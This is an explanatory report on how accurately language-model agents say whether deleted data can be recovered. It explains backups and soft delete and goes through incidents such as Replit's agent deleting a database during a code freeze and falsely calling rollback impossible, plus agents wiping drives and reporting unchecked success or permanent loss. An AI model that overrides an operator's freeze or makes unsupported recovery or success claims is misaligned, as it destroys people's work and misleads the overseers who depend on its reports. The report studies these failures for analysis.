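# How accurate language-model agents are when they say whether lost data can be recovered

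## What it means to say that lost data can be recovered

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, querying a database or calling a cloud provider's programming interface (API). Software teams give agents work that involves deleting files, tables and servers, and sometimes an agent deletes the wrong one. The operator, who runs the agent and must decide what to do after a loss, often asks it whether the data can be recovered. The agent's answer is a recoverability claim, meaning a statement that someone can, cannot or may be able to restore particular data, or that a backup exists. Such claims can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In a pessimistic case from 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit told a user that a deleted database could not be rolled back, but the rollback worked.

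The harness is ordinary software that runs between the model and its tools. It passes tool results to the model, limits the model's actions and shows its messages to the operator. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the model and the harness as one unit because a test of an agent always tests both. The model can draw only on the text that the harness passes to it and on what it learned in training. If no command has listed the backups and no document in the session describes them, the model has no information about this particular system's backups.

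Anthropic also separates the transcript, the record of everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which it left the system. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If an agent reports that a task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise, the report is a false success. Recoverability is harder to check than a booking, which takes one query, because "the table is recoverable" is a prediction about what would happen if somebody tried to restore it.

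### Copies and delayed erasure

A restore can work only if a copy escaped the deletion, or if the system has not yet erased what it deleted.

The most familiar kind of copy is the backup. *Backup*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it by its purpose, "to facilitate recovery if necessary". A shop that copies its order database to a second storage account every night has a backup. Many other copies do not serve that purpose. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, distinguishes backups from archives, which hold records for auditors and which nobody can load back into a running application. Replicas, the synchronised copies that keep a service fast and available, are no substitute for backups either, because a mistaken delete spreads to every replica, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

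A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment, such as just before an engineer upgrades a server. To save space, it stores only the differences from the original data. Snapshots are therefore often useless if the original is gone, as Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) point out in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft that NIST published in July.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. A team that rolls a server back to noon gets the noon version of everything on it and loses anything written after noon.

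Under soft delete, a system hides deleted data immediately but erases it only after a set period, so an administrator can restore a file a colleague deleted last week. Google gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common periods.

Hosting companies may also keep their own copy of a customer's data, which the customer's account may not be able to see. For example, the customer's control panel might show no copy, but the company's support staff could restore the disk from their own storage. Google describes one such arrangement, called "lazy deletion", in which the customer's application immediately loses access to the data but the provider keeps them for up to a few weeks.

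### What has to be true for a restore to work

Before relying on a claim that lost data can be restored, an operator needs to know whether a copy exists, whether it covers the lost data, how old it is, who is allowed to access it, when it expires, and whether anyone has tested a restore.

It is easy to be wrong even about whether a backup exists. On 31 January 2017, staff at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted data from the main database server, leaving about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB. No AI agent was involved. InfoQ (2017) reported that the team checked its backups and found that the regular ones had not been working, the ones in Amazon's S3 storage were empty, and disk snapshots were not running on the database machines. An engineer had happened to make a snapshot six hours before the deletion. Anyone who relied on the documented backup arrangements that night would have listed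 several copies that were unusable.

A true statement about a backup can mislead most about what the backup covers and how old it is. Suppose that an agent deletes a shop's orders table at 15:00, and that the last nightly copy dates from 02:00. If the operator asks whether there is a backup, the agent can correctly say yes. But the copy contains none of the orders placed in the last thirteen hours, and it still lists as active an order that a customer cancelled at 10:00. Rolling back the whole database would also discard thirteen hours of changes to tables that the agent never touched.

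GitLab had a gap of this kind. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the company permanently lost changes made between 17:20 and midnight UTC, and estimates that the loss affected roughly 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments. An organisation can decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate by setting a recovery point objective, which NIST's *RPO* entry defines as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a five-minute limit on lost data, which requires a snapshot at least every five minutes. With its nightly copy, the shop would exceed that limit every day from 02:05 onwards.

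Even when a suitable copy exists, the agent may be unable to access it. Its login may not open the account that holds the copy, or the copy may be in an off-site vault that closes at night. Data can also be unrecoverable while still on a provider's disks, because they can no longer be read. In its account of how it deletes customer data, Google Cloud describes destroying the encryption keys, which makes the data unreadable before the system has overwritten the data in its active and backup storage.

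Copies also expire. According to *Backups*, part of the documentation of the cloud hosting company Railway, daily backups last 6 days, weekly ones 27 and monthly ones 89. Wiping a volume (a unit of storage) there also deletes all of its backups, so a single command can destroy both the data and the means of restoring them. Providers' own copies have limits too. Google's policy on the data it collects from users allows a recovery period of up to a month after a deletion, and data can remain in its backup storage for up to six months. A recoverability claim is therefore true or false as of a certain time. A wrong report that everything is gone becomes correct if an operator believes it and does nothing until the last copy expires.

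A restore test involves restoring a copy to a separate place and checking its contents, without touching the live system. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend doing this periodically and checking that the restore finishes within the time the organisation needs. An answer about whether data can be recovered should include how long recovery takes, because a copy that takes three weeks to load may be of little use to a business that has to open tomorrow.

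### The two errors

An agent can say that data are recoverable, that they are lost, or that it does not know. The data are in fact either recoverable or lost. That gives six combinations, two of which are errors.

| The agent's claim | The data are recoverable | The data are lost |
|---|---|---|
| "They are recoverable" | Correct | False assurance of recovery |
| "They are lost" | False report of loss | Correct |
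| "I don't know" | Abstention | Abstention |

An agent gives a false assurance of recovery when it wrongly claims that a backup exists or that a restore will work. It makes a false report of loss when it claims that nobody can restore the data but somebody can. An agent that abstains, by answering that it does not know whether the data can be recovered, avoids both errors, but this is not much help if it could have found out with one command.

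The table applies to each part of the lost data separately. In the shop's case, "the orders are recoverable" is correct for orders that existed at 02:00 but a false assurance for later ones. To be accurate, an agent has to give a separate answer for each part.

People made both errors long before agents did. Google describes an unnamed email provider whose users went more than a week without their accounts, expecting to get them back. The provider then announced that all past mail and contacts were permanently lost. Several days later it announced that it could recover them after all, but some users had already moved elsewhere.

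### Truth, evidence and confidence

An operator needs to know whether any evidence supports a claim, as well as whether it is true. A claim is unsupported if no tool result or document in the session bears on it. If an agent says "there is a nightly backup" without having looked, and there happens to be one, the claim is true but unsupported. The operator cannot tell from reading the claim whether the guess was right. A claim can also be supported but false, as when an agent reads a listing that shows last night's copy and reports that the data are recoverable, but the copy is damaged.

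Scoring agents only on whether their claims are true would reward lucky guesses and penalise agents that honestly report what a misleading listing shows. Anthropic recommends a separate groundedness check for research agents, to test whether the sources an agent retrieved support what it wrote. The same check suits claims about recoverability, with tool results in place of sources.

The remaining property is whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. Suppose an agent has only seen a list of copies. "All your data are safe" overstates what it has found. "A copy from 02:00 is listed; I have not opened it, and it cannot contain today's orders" claims only what the list supports. Hedging does not make up for missing evidence. If an agent that has checked nothing says "The data are probably gone", it is still guessing, and an operator may well act on the "gone" and forget the "probably".

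### Evidence from weakest to strongest

General knowledge is the weakest ground for a claim. An agent that says the shop "should have" nightly copies because most shops do is relying on training text about how databases and cloud services usually behave. This system may behave differently, and the usual behaviour also changes. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, in March 2024 the company turned on soft delete, with seven days of protection by default, for all new and existing buckets (the containers in which customers store files). An answer about a deleted file that was right in February of that year could therefore have been wrong in April.

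Product documentation is better because it gives the service's current rules, but it doesn't show how a particular customer has set up the service. Google Cloud customers, for example, can change the seven-day retention period for each bucket. Railway's documentation explains how long a daily backup lasts, but not whether anyone scheduled daily backups for the volume that has just disappeared.

A listing of copies comes from the affected system. It shows that the system has a record of a copy and when the copy was made. A reader can use it to work out the shop's thirteen-hour gap but can learn little from it about what the copy contains.

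Someone has to open a copy to check whether it contains the lost data. An agent that finds the orders table in the 02:00 file, counts its rows and reads the time of the newest order has good evidence that it does. But this inspection doesn't show whether the whole copy will load. Google describes a full backup from three years ago followed by daily incremental backups, which store only what changed since the previous backup. To restore the latest state, an engineer must process a chain of more than 1,000 interdependent backups, and each one adds a risk of failure. Inspecting the newest backup would not reveal a broken one in the middle of the chain.

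A restore test is the strongest evidence because it performs the recovery that the claim predicts. Google's engineers had simulated restores from tape many times before Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, so they could tell people how long the recovery would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time. However, they warn that parts of a recovery process can break soon after a successful run, so a test of the copy that the operator means to use is stronger evidence than a test of last month's copy.

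This ranking works better for claims of recovery than for claims of loss. One successful restore proves that the data are recoverable, but no single observation proves that they are lost, because a copy may exist somewhere nobody has looked. An empty listing shows only that this account, with these permissions, can find no copy in this place. A customer would see the same result during a lazy deletion, while the provider still held everything. Good evidence of loss has to cover the other places a copy could be, which usually means asking the provider. An agent that has run one query has much stronger grounds to say "I found no copy" than to say that no copy exists.

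An agent's false claim is a lie only if the agent believes it is false and makes it to mislead, though people often call other false claims lies too. A false claim can also be an error that comes from an honest misreading, such as taking 02:00 for 20:00, or a confabulation, which is fluent, plausible text that fills a gap in knowledge without any intent to deceive. The wording of a false claim rarely shows which of these it is, but the record of tool calls can at least show whether the agent checked anything before it answered.

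## What agents have said after deletions, and what turned out to be true

To judge an agent's claim about whether deleted data can be recovered, we need to know what the agent claimed, what evidence it had, whether anyone could restore the data, and how that became known. Published accounts of deletions by agents rarely include all four facts, and many focus on the agent's apology instead. The July 2025 deletion on Replit is the most fully documented case, although accounts of it conflict in places.

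### The Replit rollback

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an events business and online community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out vibe coding, in which a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. He used Replit's agent, which ran on a combination of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. By the ninth day he had an app with a database of business contacts. He had also ordered a freeze on all changes, warning the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

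The agent ran a database command despite a code freeze, wiping the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* takes these figures from the agent's own admission.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts of 18 July about what the agent told him. The agent said that Replit's built-in rollback did not support databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Somebody tried the rollback anyway, and Lemkin then wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

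The agent was more reliable about the damage. It named the command it had run and admitted that it had broken the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later. The agent's transcript contained the command, so it had a record to rely on.

The agent seems to have had no comparable basis for its answer about recovery. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as writing that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr specifies that the missing documents covered backups and rollback. The passages news outlets quoted do not show the agent listing saved versions of the database or attempting a restore before it declared those versions destroyed. On that evidence, the claim was unsupported as well as false. However, The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the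 full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot rule out that the agent ran a check and misread the result.

SaaStr's account describes the false claim as deception, while Masad's explanation suggests the agent didn't know the claim was false. Fortune reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have made its answer up or might not have known which recovery options existed.

It is less clear how much data the rollback restored. Lemkin wrote that it worked, and SaaStr calls the recovery successful, but neither says how many records came back or when the checkpoint (the saved version) he used was made. The rollback would not have restored any contacts added between the checkpoint and the deletion.

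The accounts also disagree about who restored the data. Lemkin credited the rollback feature. Fortune wrote that he recovered the data "manually". A Fast Company article, quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. All three could be loose descriptions of Lemkin pressing Replit's rollback button. But if Replit's staff had to restore the data from a copy that only they could access, the agent was wrong that all versions were gone but may have been right that the customer's own rollback would fail. Lemkin's post is the best evidence because he was there and wrote it the same day.

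### How the right answer changed

Replit had already explained in its quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes as well as code changes. A user who had read the guide could have corrected the agent.

However, the feature was only two months old. Replit (2025) announced it as "time travel" in its changelog for 16 May. According to Neon, the database company whose technology the feature uses, Replit could already roll back code, and the new version also saved the state of the database with each entry in an app's history. The agent's statement that rollback did not support databases therefore resembles a description of the older product. Nobody has shown that the model was drawing on old text about Replit, and old text would not explain the agent's other statement, that it had destroyed every version.

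After the incident, Replit began separating each app's development database, which the agent can change, from its production database, which holds live data. Masad also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and pointed users to a one-click restore of the whole project. The only announced change that dealt directly with the false claim was forcing the agent to search Replit's documentation. SaaStr expected that the agent would "presumably" describe recovery options accurately from then on, but reports no test of this.

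Separating the databases also changed the correct answer to whether a rollback could restore live data. Before that, the preview and live versions of SaaStr's app used the same database, which SaaStr admits it had never realised. The quick-start guide said that rollback covered the "entire development environment", so a rollback presumably restored the live records in the shared database too.

According to Replit's later help page, *Data recovery*, a checkpoint rollback never touches the production database on an app with two databases. Customers restore production data with a separate tool, which can return the database to any second within a set period, seven days by default. A customer can shorten that period to six hours or switch the tool off. An agent that now tells a customer "a checkpoint rollback cannot restore your production database" is right, but if it concludes that the data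 are lost, it will usually be wrong, at least in the first week after the deletion.

Documentation can also be inconsistent. According to *Data recovery*, a checkpoint rollback restores the development database along with the code. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* says a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. The two pages may describe different versions of the product. An agent that found only one of them could give a customer the wrong instructions while quoting its source correctly.

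A documented restore can also fail. In *Lost of database records*, a thread on Replit's user forum, a customer describes losing every record in a database on a Sunday evening. The customer was not worried at first, because the project had seven days of history, but the restore failed with an error. By Friday the customer was still waiting for Replit's support, and the seven days were nearly over. No agent appears to have promised this customer anything, but an agent that had read the rules and answered "you can restore any point in the last seven days" would have been wrong.

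### A deletion on Railway that may not have happened

Everyone agreed that the agent had deleted the data in the Replit case. In another case, described in a 2026 thread on the help forum of the hosting company Railway, it is unclear whether the agent did.

In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reports asking Railway's built-in agent why a database had crashed. By the user's account, the agent suggested the volume might be corrupted, said it had erased the volume and created a new one, and told the user they might want to fetch a backup if there was one. The user had no backup and believed the Hobby plan did not allow them. The post includes screenshots of the conversation, in Portuguese, with file names dated 26 May.

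The only substantive reply came from an automated support account. It read the screenshots as showing "Discarded" beside both the removal of the old volume and the creation of the new one, and "Changes discarded" at the bottom of the conversation. It concluded that Railway had never applied the changes and that the data "should still be on the original volume". It suggested that the database was still down because nobody had fixed the original crash. It also corrected the user about the plan, which does support backups.

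If this reading is right, the agent reported an erasure that never happened and sent the user looking for a backup they did not need. The agent could have avoided the mistake by checking the status of its own changes, but the thread does not show whether it did. If the reading is wrong, the user had just lost a database and the support account's assurance was false.

The support account also had limited evidence. A "Discarded" label is good evidence that a requested change did not go through, but it does not show what is on the disk, and nothing in the reply suggests that the support software examined the volume. The user wrote that the agent had wiped all the data, but it is also unclear whether the user had opened the database and found it empty or was repeating what the agent had said.

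The user did not post a confirmation in the thread, and the truth about the volume never became public. About a week after the reply, Railway's software marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

The agent's remark about a backup is also questionable. If the erasure had succeeded, it would have deleted Railway's backups of the volume too, so the advice would probably have helped only a user who kept a copy elsewhere. The user's account does not mention a warning about this.

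### Antigravity and the Recycle Bin

In late 2025, a user building an app with Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with agents, needed to restart a server. The agent said this required clearing a cache of temporary files, but the command it ran emptied the user's D: drive. In *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, Landymore quotes the conversation that followed. The agent said it was looking at the logs from an earlier step and that its command appeared to have targeted the root of the drive (the folder that contains everything else) instead of the project's folder.

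The agent cited evidence for this claim about what had happened. When the user then wrote that they had lost everything, the agent replied that it was "absolutely devastated". Landymore quotes no attempt by the agent to check whether the user was right. The user did not get the data back, so the agent may well have been right to accept the loss, but its only basis for doing so in the published exchange was the user's word.

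The Windows command *rmdir*, or *rd* for short, removes a folder without moving anything to the Recycle Bin, where users would naturally look because it keeps files deleted from the desktop. Adding */s* makes the command remove everything inside the folder as well. Adding */q*, for "quiet", stops it from asking for confirmation first, but files bypass the Recycle Bin with or without this option.

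Suppose an agent tells an operator that the deleted files are not in the Recycle Bin because the quiet flag, */q*, made the command bypass it. The operator will find the bin empty, but the reason is wrong. An operator who believes it may allow the same command without */q* next time, expecting to recover any mistakenly deleted files from the bin.

The files may be recoverable even if they aren't in the Recycle Bin. Windows may have an earlier version of the folder, and recovery software can sometimes read deleted files until new data overwrites them.

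In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes a Claude agent that blamed an *rd /s /q* command, which had been running for more than 16 minutes, for deleting an entire web application. The agent wrote that the source files were "all gone". That fairly describes an emptied folder, but the agent would have needed to look for other copies to say whether the files could be recovered, and the quoted confession mentions no such search. Whether the files were ever recovered is unknown.

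Someone answering a similar complaint about a Mac handled the question better, with suitable caution and advice on where to look next. In a support reply to *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, they explain that this kind of deletion "usually bypasses Trash", so the files most likely are not there. They direct the user to Time Machine, Apple's backup program, or any other recent backup.

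### Claude Opus 5 and the Supabase database

By July 2026, at least one agent had promptly reported a deletion. Antipov's article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted on Supabase, and had let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

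The accident involved Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To work out what has changed, Prisma can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that it empties and then rebuilds from a folder of saved instructions. Claude gave Prisma the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and started to rebuild it from an outdated folder.

A few minutes later Claude wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame, and that it had to report this immediately. The reset had affected all 22 tables and deleted user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools.

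The agent reported the damage promptly and apparently accurately, but Antipov records nothing it said about backups, so there is no recoverability claim to assess. The word "destroyed" was true of the live tables, but a developer who took it to mean that the data were gone for good would have been mistaken, since much of the information could be restored from backups and other sources. The recovery was still only partial, and the developer had to rebuild the site and fill the database again.

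A quick check could also have misled the agent in the other direction. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, vanished completely because the outdated instructions did not mention them. The other twenty were presumably back in place but empty. An agent that listed the table names would have seen most of them and might have reported little damage, although counting the rows would have revealed the loss.

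This case and Replit's do not show that agents became more honest within a year. The Replit agent also admitted the deletion, although only after Lemkin confronted it. Its serious error was about recovery, and Antipov quotes nothing from Claude on that subject, so there is no way to tell what Claude would have said if the developer had asked whether the data could be recovered.

It is not unusual for developers to recover lost data from scattered sources. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how an agent's clean-up step deleted Sebastien Guillemot's whole home directory. He had no daily backup, but he got most of his data back from the logs of earlier agent sessions, the package manager Nix, and Git, which keeps the history of a project's files. The article doesn't mention the agent saying anything about recovery.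 If the agent had looked for a backup, found none and told Guillemot that his data were lost, it would have had some evidence for the claim, but the claim would have been largely false.

### Backups that did not exist

The agents' errors so far were all too pessimistic, or may have been. As of October 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of an agent falsely saying that lost data could be recovered.

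The nearest thing to a documented case is an accusation in *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Google's Gemini command-line agent was "generating fake recovery reports claiming everything was fixed". The accusation appears in a list of grievances, next to a complaint that the agent deleted a folder because it was named after a competitor's product. It would count if true, but the post does not quote the recovery reports or describe what anyone found on checking them, so the evidence is too weak.

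A product's controls can also imply that lost data is recoverable. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user describes an editing command that opened each file for writing before reading it. This emptied the file, so the command had nothing to copy back. It ruined about 54 files. Antigravity has a button to undo changes back to a chosen point in the conversation, but pressing it did not restore the files. The false assurance came from the button's label, so an agent that told the user to press it would only have been repeating Google's promise.

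The same report says that the program compiled without errors during the agent's session, but this happened before the destructive command, so it did not show that the files were intact afterward. The user also found about 6,000 deleted lines by running a Git comparison. Git can only list deleted lines if it still has the earlier version, so at least those lines were probably recoverable even though the undo button had failed.

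The lack of good cases is weak evidence that agents seldom make this error. False assurances may go unreported, because an operator who tries to use the promised backup and finds it missing may blame a failed backup system and never mention what the agent said. Something similar happened at the television company TV4, although no claim by an agent was reported. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays an account from anonymous sources that an agent had erased a finished season. TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup system for the loss, and the company denied that AI had caused the deletion.

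### What the incident record can show

A false report of loss is hard to detect because an operator who believes it has no reason to attempt a restore. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and found that the agent was wrong. If he had believed the agent and rebuilt his database by hand, the incident would look like a permanent loss that the agent had reported correctly. Some other losses that people report as final may also have been recoverable, and nothing published about the Antigravity drive or Saw_Moe's web application rules this out.

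Correct claims hardly ever reach the public. If an agent deletes a table but correctly tells the operator to restore the 02:00 copy, the harm is minor and few people write about it. They are even less likely to write about an agent that says "I don't know, ask your provider." Without a count of these cases, nobody can calculate how often agents' claims are wrong. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since a more widely used model can draw more complaints even if it is right more often.

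Publicly reported cases also come disproportionately from people with an audience. Lemkin was already posting daily about his experiment when the deletion happened, which is largely why so much of his conversation with the agent is public.

Press coverage can repeat an agent's false claim of permanent loss as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that the Replit deletion could not be reversed, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it as a deletion "without warning or rollback". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) under a title that ends in "Loss of Production Data". A researcher who classified incidents by these descriptions would count the best-documented false report of loss as true. ITPro's *The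 Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* makes a smaller error that could also mislead, saying at one point that the agent deleted a company's "entire codebase", although Lemkin's posts concern a database.

Records of what agents said can also be lost. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, a Replit rollback discarded both the database changes and the agent's conversation since the checkpoint. Recovering the data could therefore delete the agent's copy of its false claim, and Lemkin's screenshots became the main record of it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who lost about 48,000 files to an agent in 2026 and has since deleted the Reddit post about it. The article quotes the agent's admission but no statement about whether the files could be recovered. The user of Google's Gemini command-line tool, whose agent called a loss "irreversible"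 in July 2025, has also deleted the original post.

Few cases are documented, even counting the 2026 deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. In the Replit case, an agent declared data unrecoverable when a working rollback was available. Most of the other cases lack either a clear claim by the agent or a known outcome. Measuring how often agents are wrong would require experiments in which researchers know in advance whether the data can be restored and control what the agent can see.

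## How a model comes to make the claim without checking

Suppose the shop's agent has just deleted the orders table, and the operator types "Can we get it back?" The harness sends the model one long text, called the context, which contains the instructions of the company that built the product, descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far, the commands the agent ran with whatever output the harness passed back, and the new question. The model then writes a reply a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of everything before it. It can start with a command that lists snapshots, which the harness runs before adding the result to the context. But unless someone has built in a requirement to check first, the model can also answer the question without running any command.

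After the deletion, the context contains the delete command and perhaps a line confirming that it ran. It usually doesn't show whether anyone scheduled nightly copies, how long the provider keeps deleted volumes, which recovery features the current version of the product has, or what is on the disk now. But the model has learned from a lot of text about databases in which people ask how to recover a table and others tell them. People who don't know the answer to a forum question seldom reply, so this text presumably contains many more answers than admissions of ignorance. Training that gives more credit for a guess than for "I don't know" can strengthen the model's tendency to answer anyway.

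How confident a reply sounds is a poor guide to whether anything supports it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary of a 2025 study, warns that models may misjudge their own confidence, but advises users to take it seriously when a model says its confidence is low. An operator can therefore learn much more from "I'm not sure the backup exists" than from "the backup definitely exists".

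Unsupported claims about recovery arise in at least four ways. The model may apply general knowledge to a particular system, assume that an earlier step worked, rely on a summary that omits a detail, or give in to an accusation.

### What a model knows about its own product

People often expect an agent to know about the product it belongs to. The Replit agent may have known little about Replit's database rollback, because its model came from Anthropic and Replit had extended rollback to databases only two months earlier. The model can observe the backup service and the permission system only through its tools, because they are separate programs.

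Two examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. After the social network X briefly suspended Grok's account, users asked Grok why. Musk wrote that the suspension was a dumb error and that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. On another occasion, somebody had altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places at the start of the context. When an AI expert asked Grok who might have done it, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. That may have been a reasonable guess, but anyone who had read the news coverage could have made it.

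Agents can look some things up, so *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an early guide for chatbot users, is too sweeping for them when it warns that anyone who asks a chatbot about itself is beginning "a creative writing exercise". A Hacker News discussion of the Gemini deletion, copied on the site frontpage, describes the limits better. One commenter argued that asking an agent why it did something is pointless because it will only act out how a person might answer. Another replied that the agent can at least read its context, which is often very long and which some products never show to the user. A third suggested writing a false history into the context and asking the model why it took those actions, and predicted that it would invent reasons for them.

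The commenters' points fit together, though they come from experience rather than experiments. The agent's context contains the answer to "Which command did you run, and what did it return?" It may not contain the answer to "Why did you do it?", and it usually doesn't contain the answer to "Can it be restored?" until the agent runs another command.

### General knowledge applied to one system

A model could easily have learned that dropped tables cannot be rolled back, which is true in some database programs. Rolling back here means cancelling a group of changes that the database has not yet made final, and these programs make the removal of a table final at once. A hosting platform's rollback to a checkpoint, however, works whether or not the removal was final. An agent that confuses the two kinds of rollback will misapply a correct fact and falsely report that the data is lost. Something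 like this may have happened on Replit, although no published evidence establishes it.

In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified report on Google's developer forum, a user says that an Antigravity agent wiped the C: drive of a Windows computer. The user quotes the agent as saying that, because a typed command had deleted the files directly, "the ONLY way to recover them right now is through disk recovery", and telling the user in capitals to stop using the computer. The advice is sound, but the agent was reasoning from general knowledge of how Windows deletes files on any computer. If this user's Documents folder was also stored with an online backup service, "ONLY" was false, and the agent could not have determined from the method of deletion whether such a backup existed.

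Comparing an agent's answers about different systems can reveal claims based on general knowledge. If the agent gives the same answer about a system with seven days of soft delete and a system with none, it is not using either system's settings.

### An earlier step assumed to have worked

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to a report carried by Slashdot, he described himself as a curious product manager and not a developer. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

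According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent correctly said that it could not rename a folder from the inside. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there, and ran *mkdir* to create the folder. By Gupta's account, this command failed, but the agent still ran commands to move the files and treated them as successful. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop. When he asked the agent to undo its work, it searched for the files but could not find them. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which here would have meant listing the folder after creating it.

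What happened to the files is less certain than the press coverage suggests. Gupta thought that Windows treats a move to a missing folder as a renaming, so each file would have taken the same new name and overwritten the one before, until only one was left. WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database's record, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, both repeat this explanation. But Gupta also wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool worked and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter on frontpage said that Windows refuses such a command because it cannot move several files onto a single file. Another noted that if Gupta were right, one file with the new folder's name would have survived, but the session's output lists no such file. Some suspected the sandbox, the restriction that was supposed to keep the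 agent inside its project folder. Nobody in the discussion worked out where the files had gone.

This uncertainty matters for judging the agent's last message, which told Gupta that it had lost his data and called the result an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". Earlier in the same message, quoted at greater length on frontpage, the agent wrote that its commands had sent the files "to an unknown location" and that security limits prevented it from searching outside the project folder. Those statements show that the agent couldn't find the files and wasn't able to look elsewhere, but not that the loss was irreversible. WinBuzzer's quotation omits the unknown location and the search limits, so its readers see only a confident confession.

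The agent therefore seems to have made two unsupported claims in one session, first that the new folder existed and later that the loss was permanent. The first mistake is easy to make because a model's own earlier words are part of its context. Once the agent has written that it will create a folder, using the folder is a natural next step, and the only sign of a problem is an error message it hasn't noticed. One commenter on frontpage had seen agents that received no sign at all that a terminal command had failed, and others that received output cut too short to be useful. In those cases the harness is partly at fault.

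The same mistake can lead an agent to say "I made a backup first" when no usable backup exists. Suppose the shop's agent writes that it will back up the orders table before changing it, and then runs a copy command. The disk is full, so the command leaves an empty file. The agent goes on to delete the table. An hour later the operator asks whether there is a backup. The context contains the agent's stated plan and a command that names the file, so the agent could easily answer "Yes, I saved a copy at 14:50", although the transcript shows only that it tried. The operator is more likely to trust this answer than a remark about what shops usually do, because it gives a time and perhaps a file name.

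Commenters on frontpage described two smaller accidents of this type, which no one has verified. In one, GitHub's Copilot agent damaged a file and said it would delete the file and "recreate it from memory". It deleted the file without first checking that its context still held enough of the original, and then could not recreate it. In the other, a Claude agent deleted a source file by mistake and ran an undo command that would normally have been the wrong one. The file came back only because the user had told the agent to save the project after every command.

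### Details lost in a summary

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, many harnesses have the model write a summary and continue from it instead of the full record, a process engineers call compaction.

Suppose that early in a long session the shop's agent lists the backups and finds last night's file, with a size of zero bytes. The file is recorded in the summary only as "nightly backup present". When the operator asks about recovery three hours later, the agent reads that line and answers that last night's copy is available. The agent did check, but the summary left out the file size, which showed that the backup was empty. The opposite error can also occur. If the provider refuses to let the agent list its snapshots, "snapshot listing failed, permission denied" may be shortened to "no snapshots", and the agent will later report a loss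 that it never established.

Such mistakes are hard to notice after compaction because the agent has only a summary of the original output. Tool results, intentions and guesses all look the same in the summary. The agent can check by running the command again or reading a stored log, if the harness kept one, but a confidently worded summary gives it no reason to.

There is little public evidence for this route, and none of the published deletion cases clearly depends on it. One commenter on frontpage asked Claude to write down what it had misunderstood after each mistake. The commenter reported that the notes sometimes helped, but that the agent usually mixed earlier requests into something different and became less predictable as the notes accumulated. This is a single user's account, and it concerns instructions rather than backups.

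### Accusation and confession

An operator who has just lost a database is likely to be angry and may send the agent more an accusation than a question. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes how a chatbot replies to a correction with "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then often makes another error.

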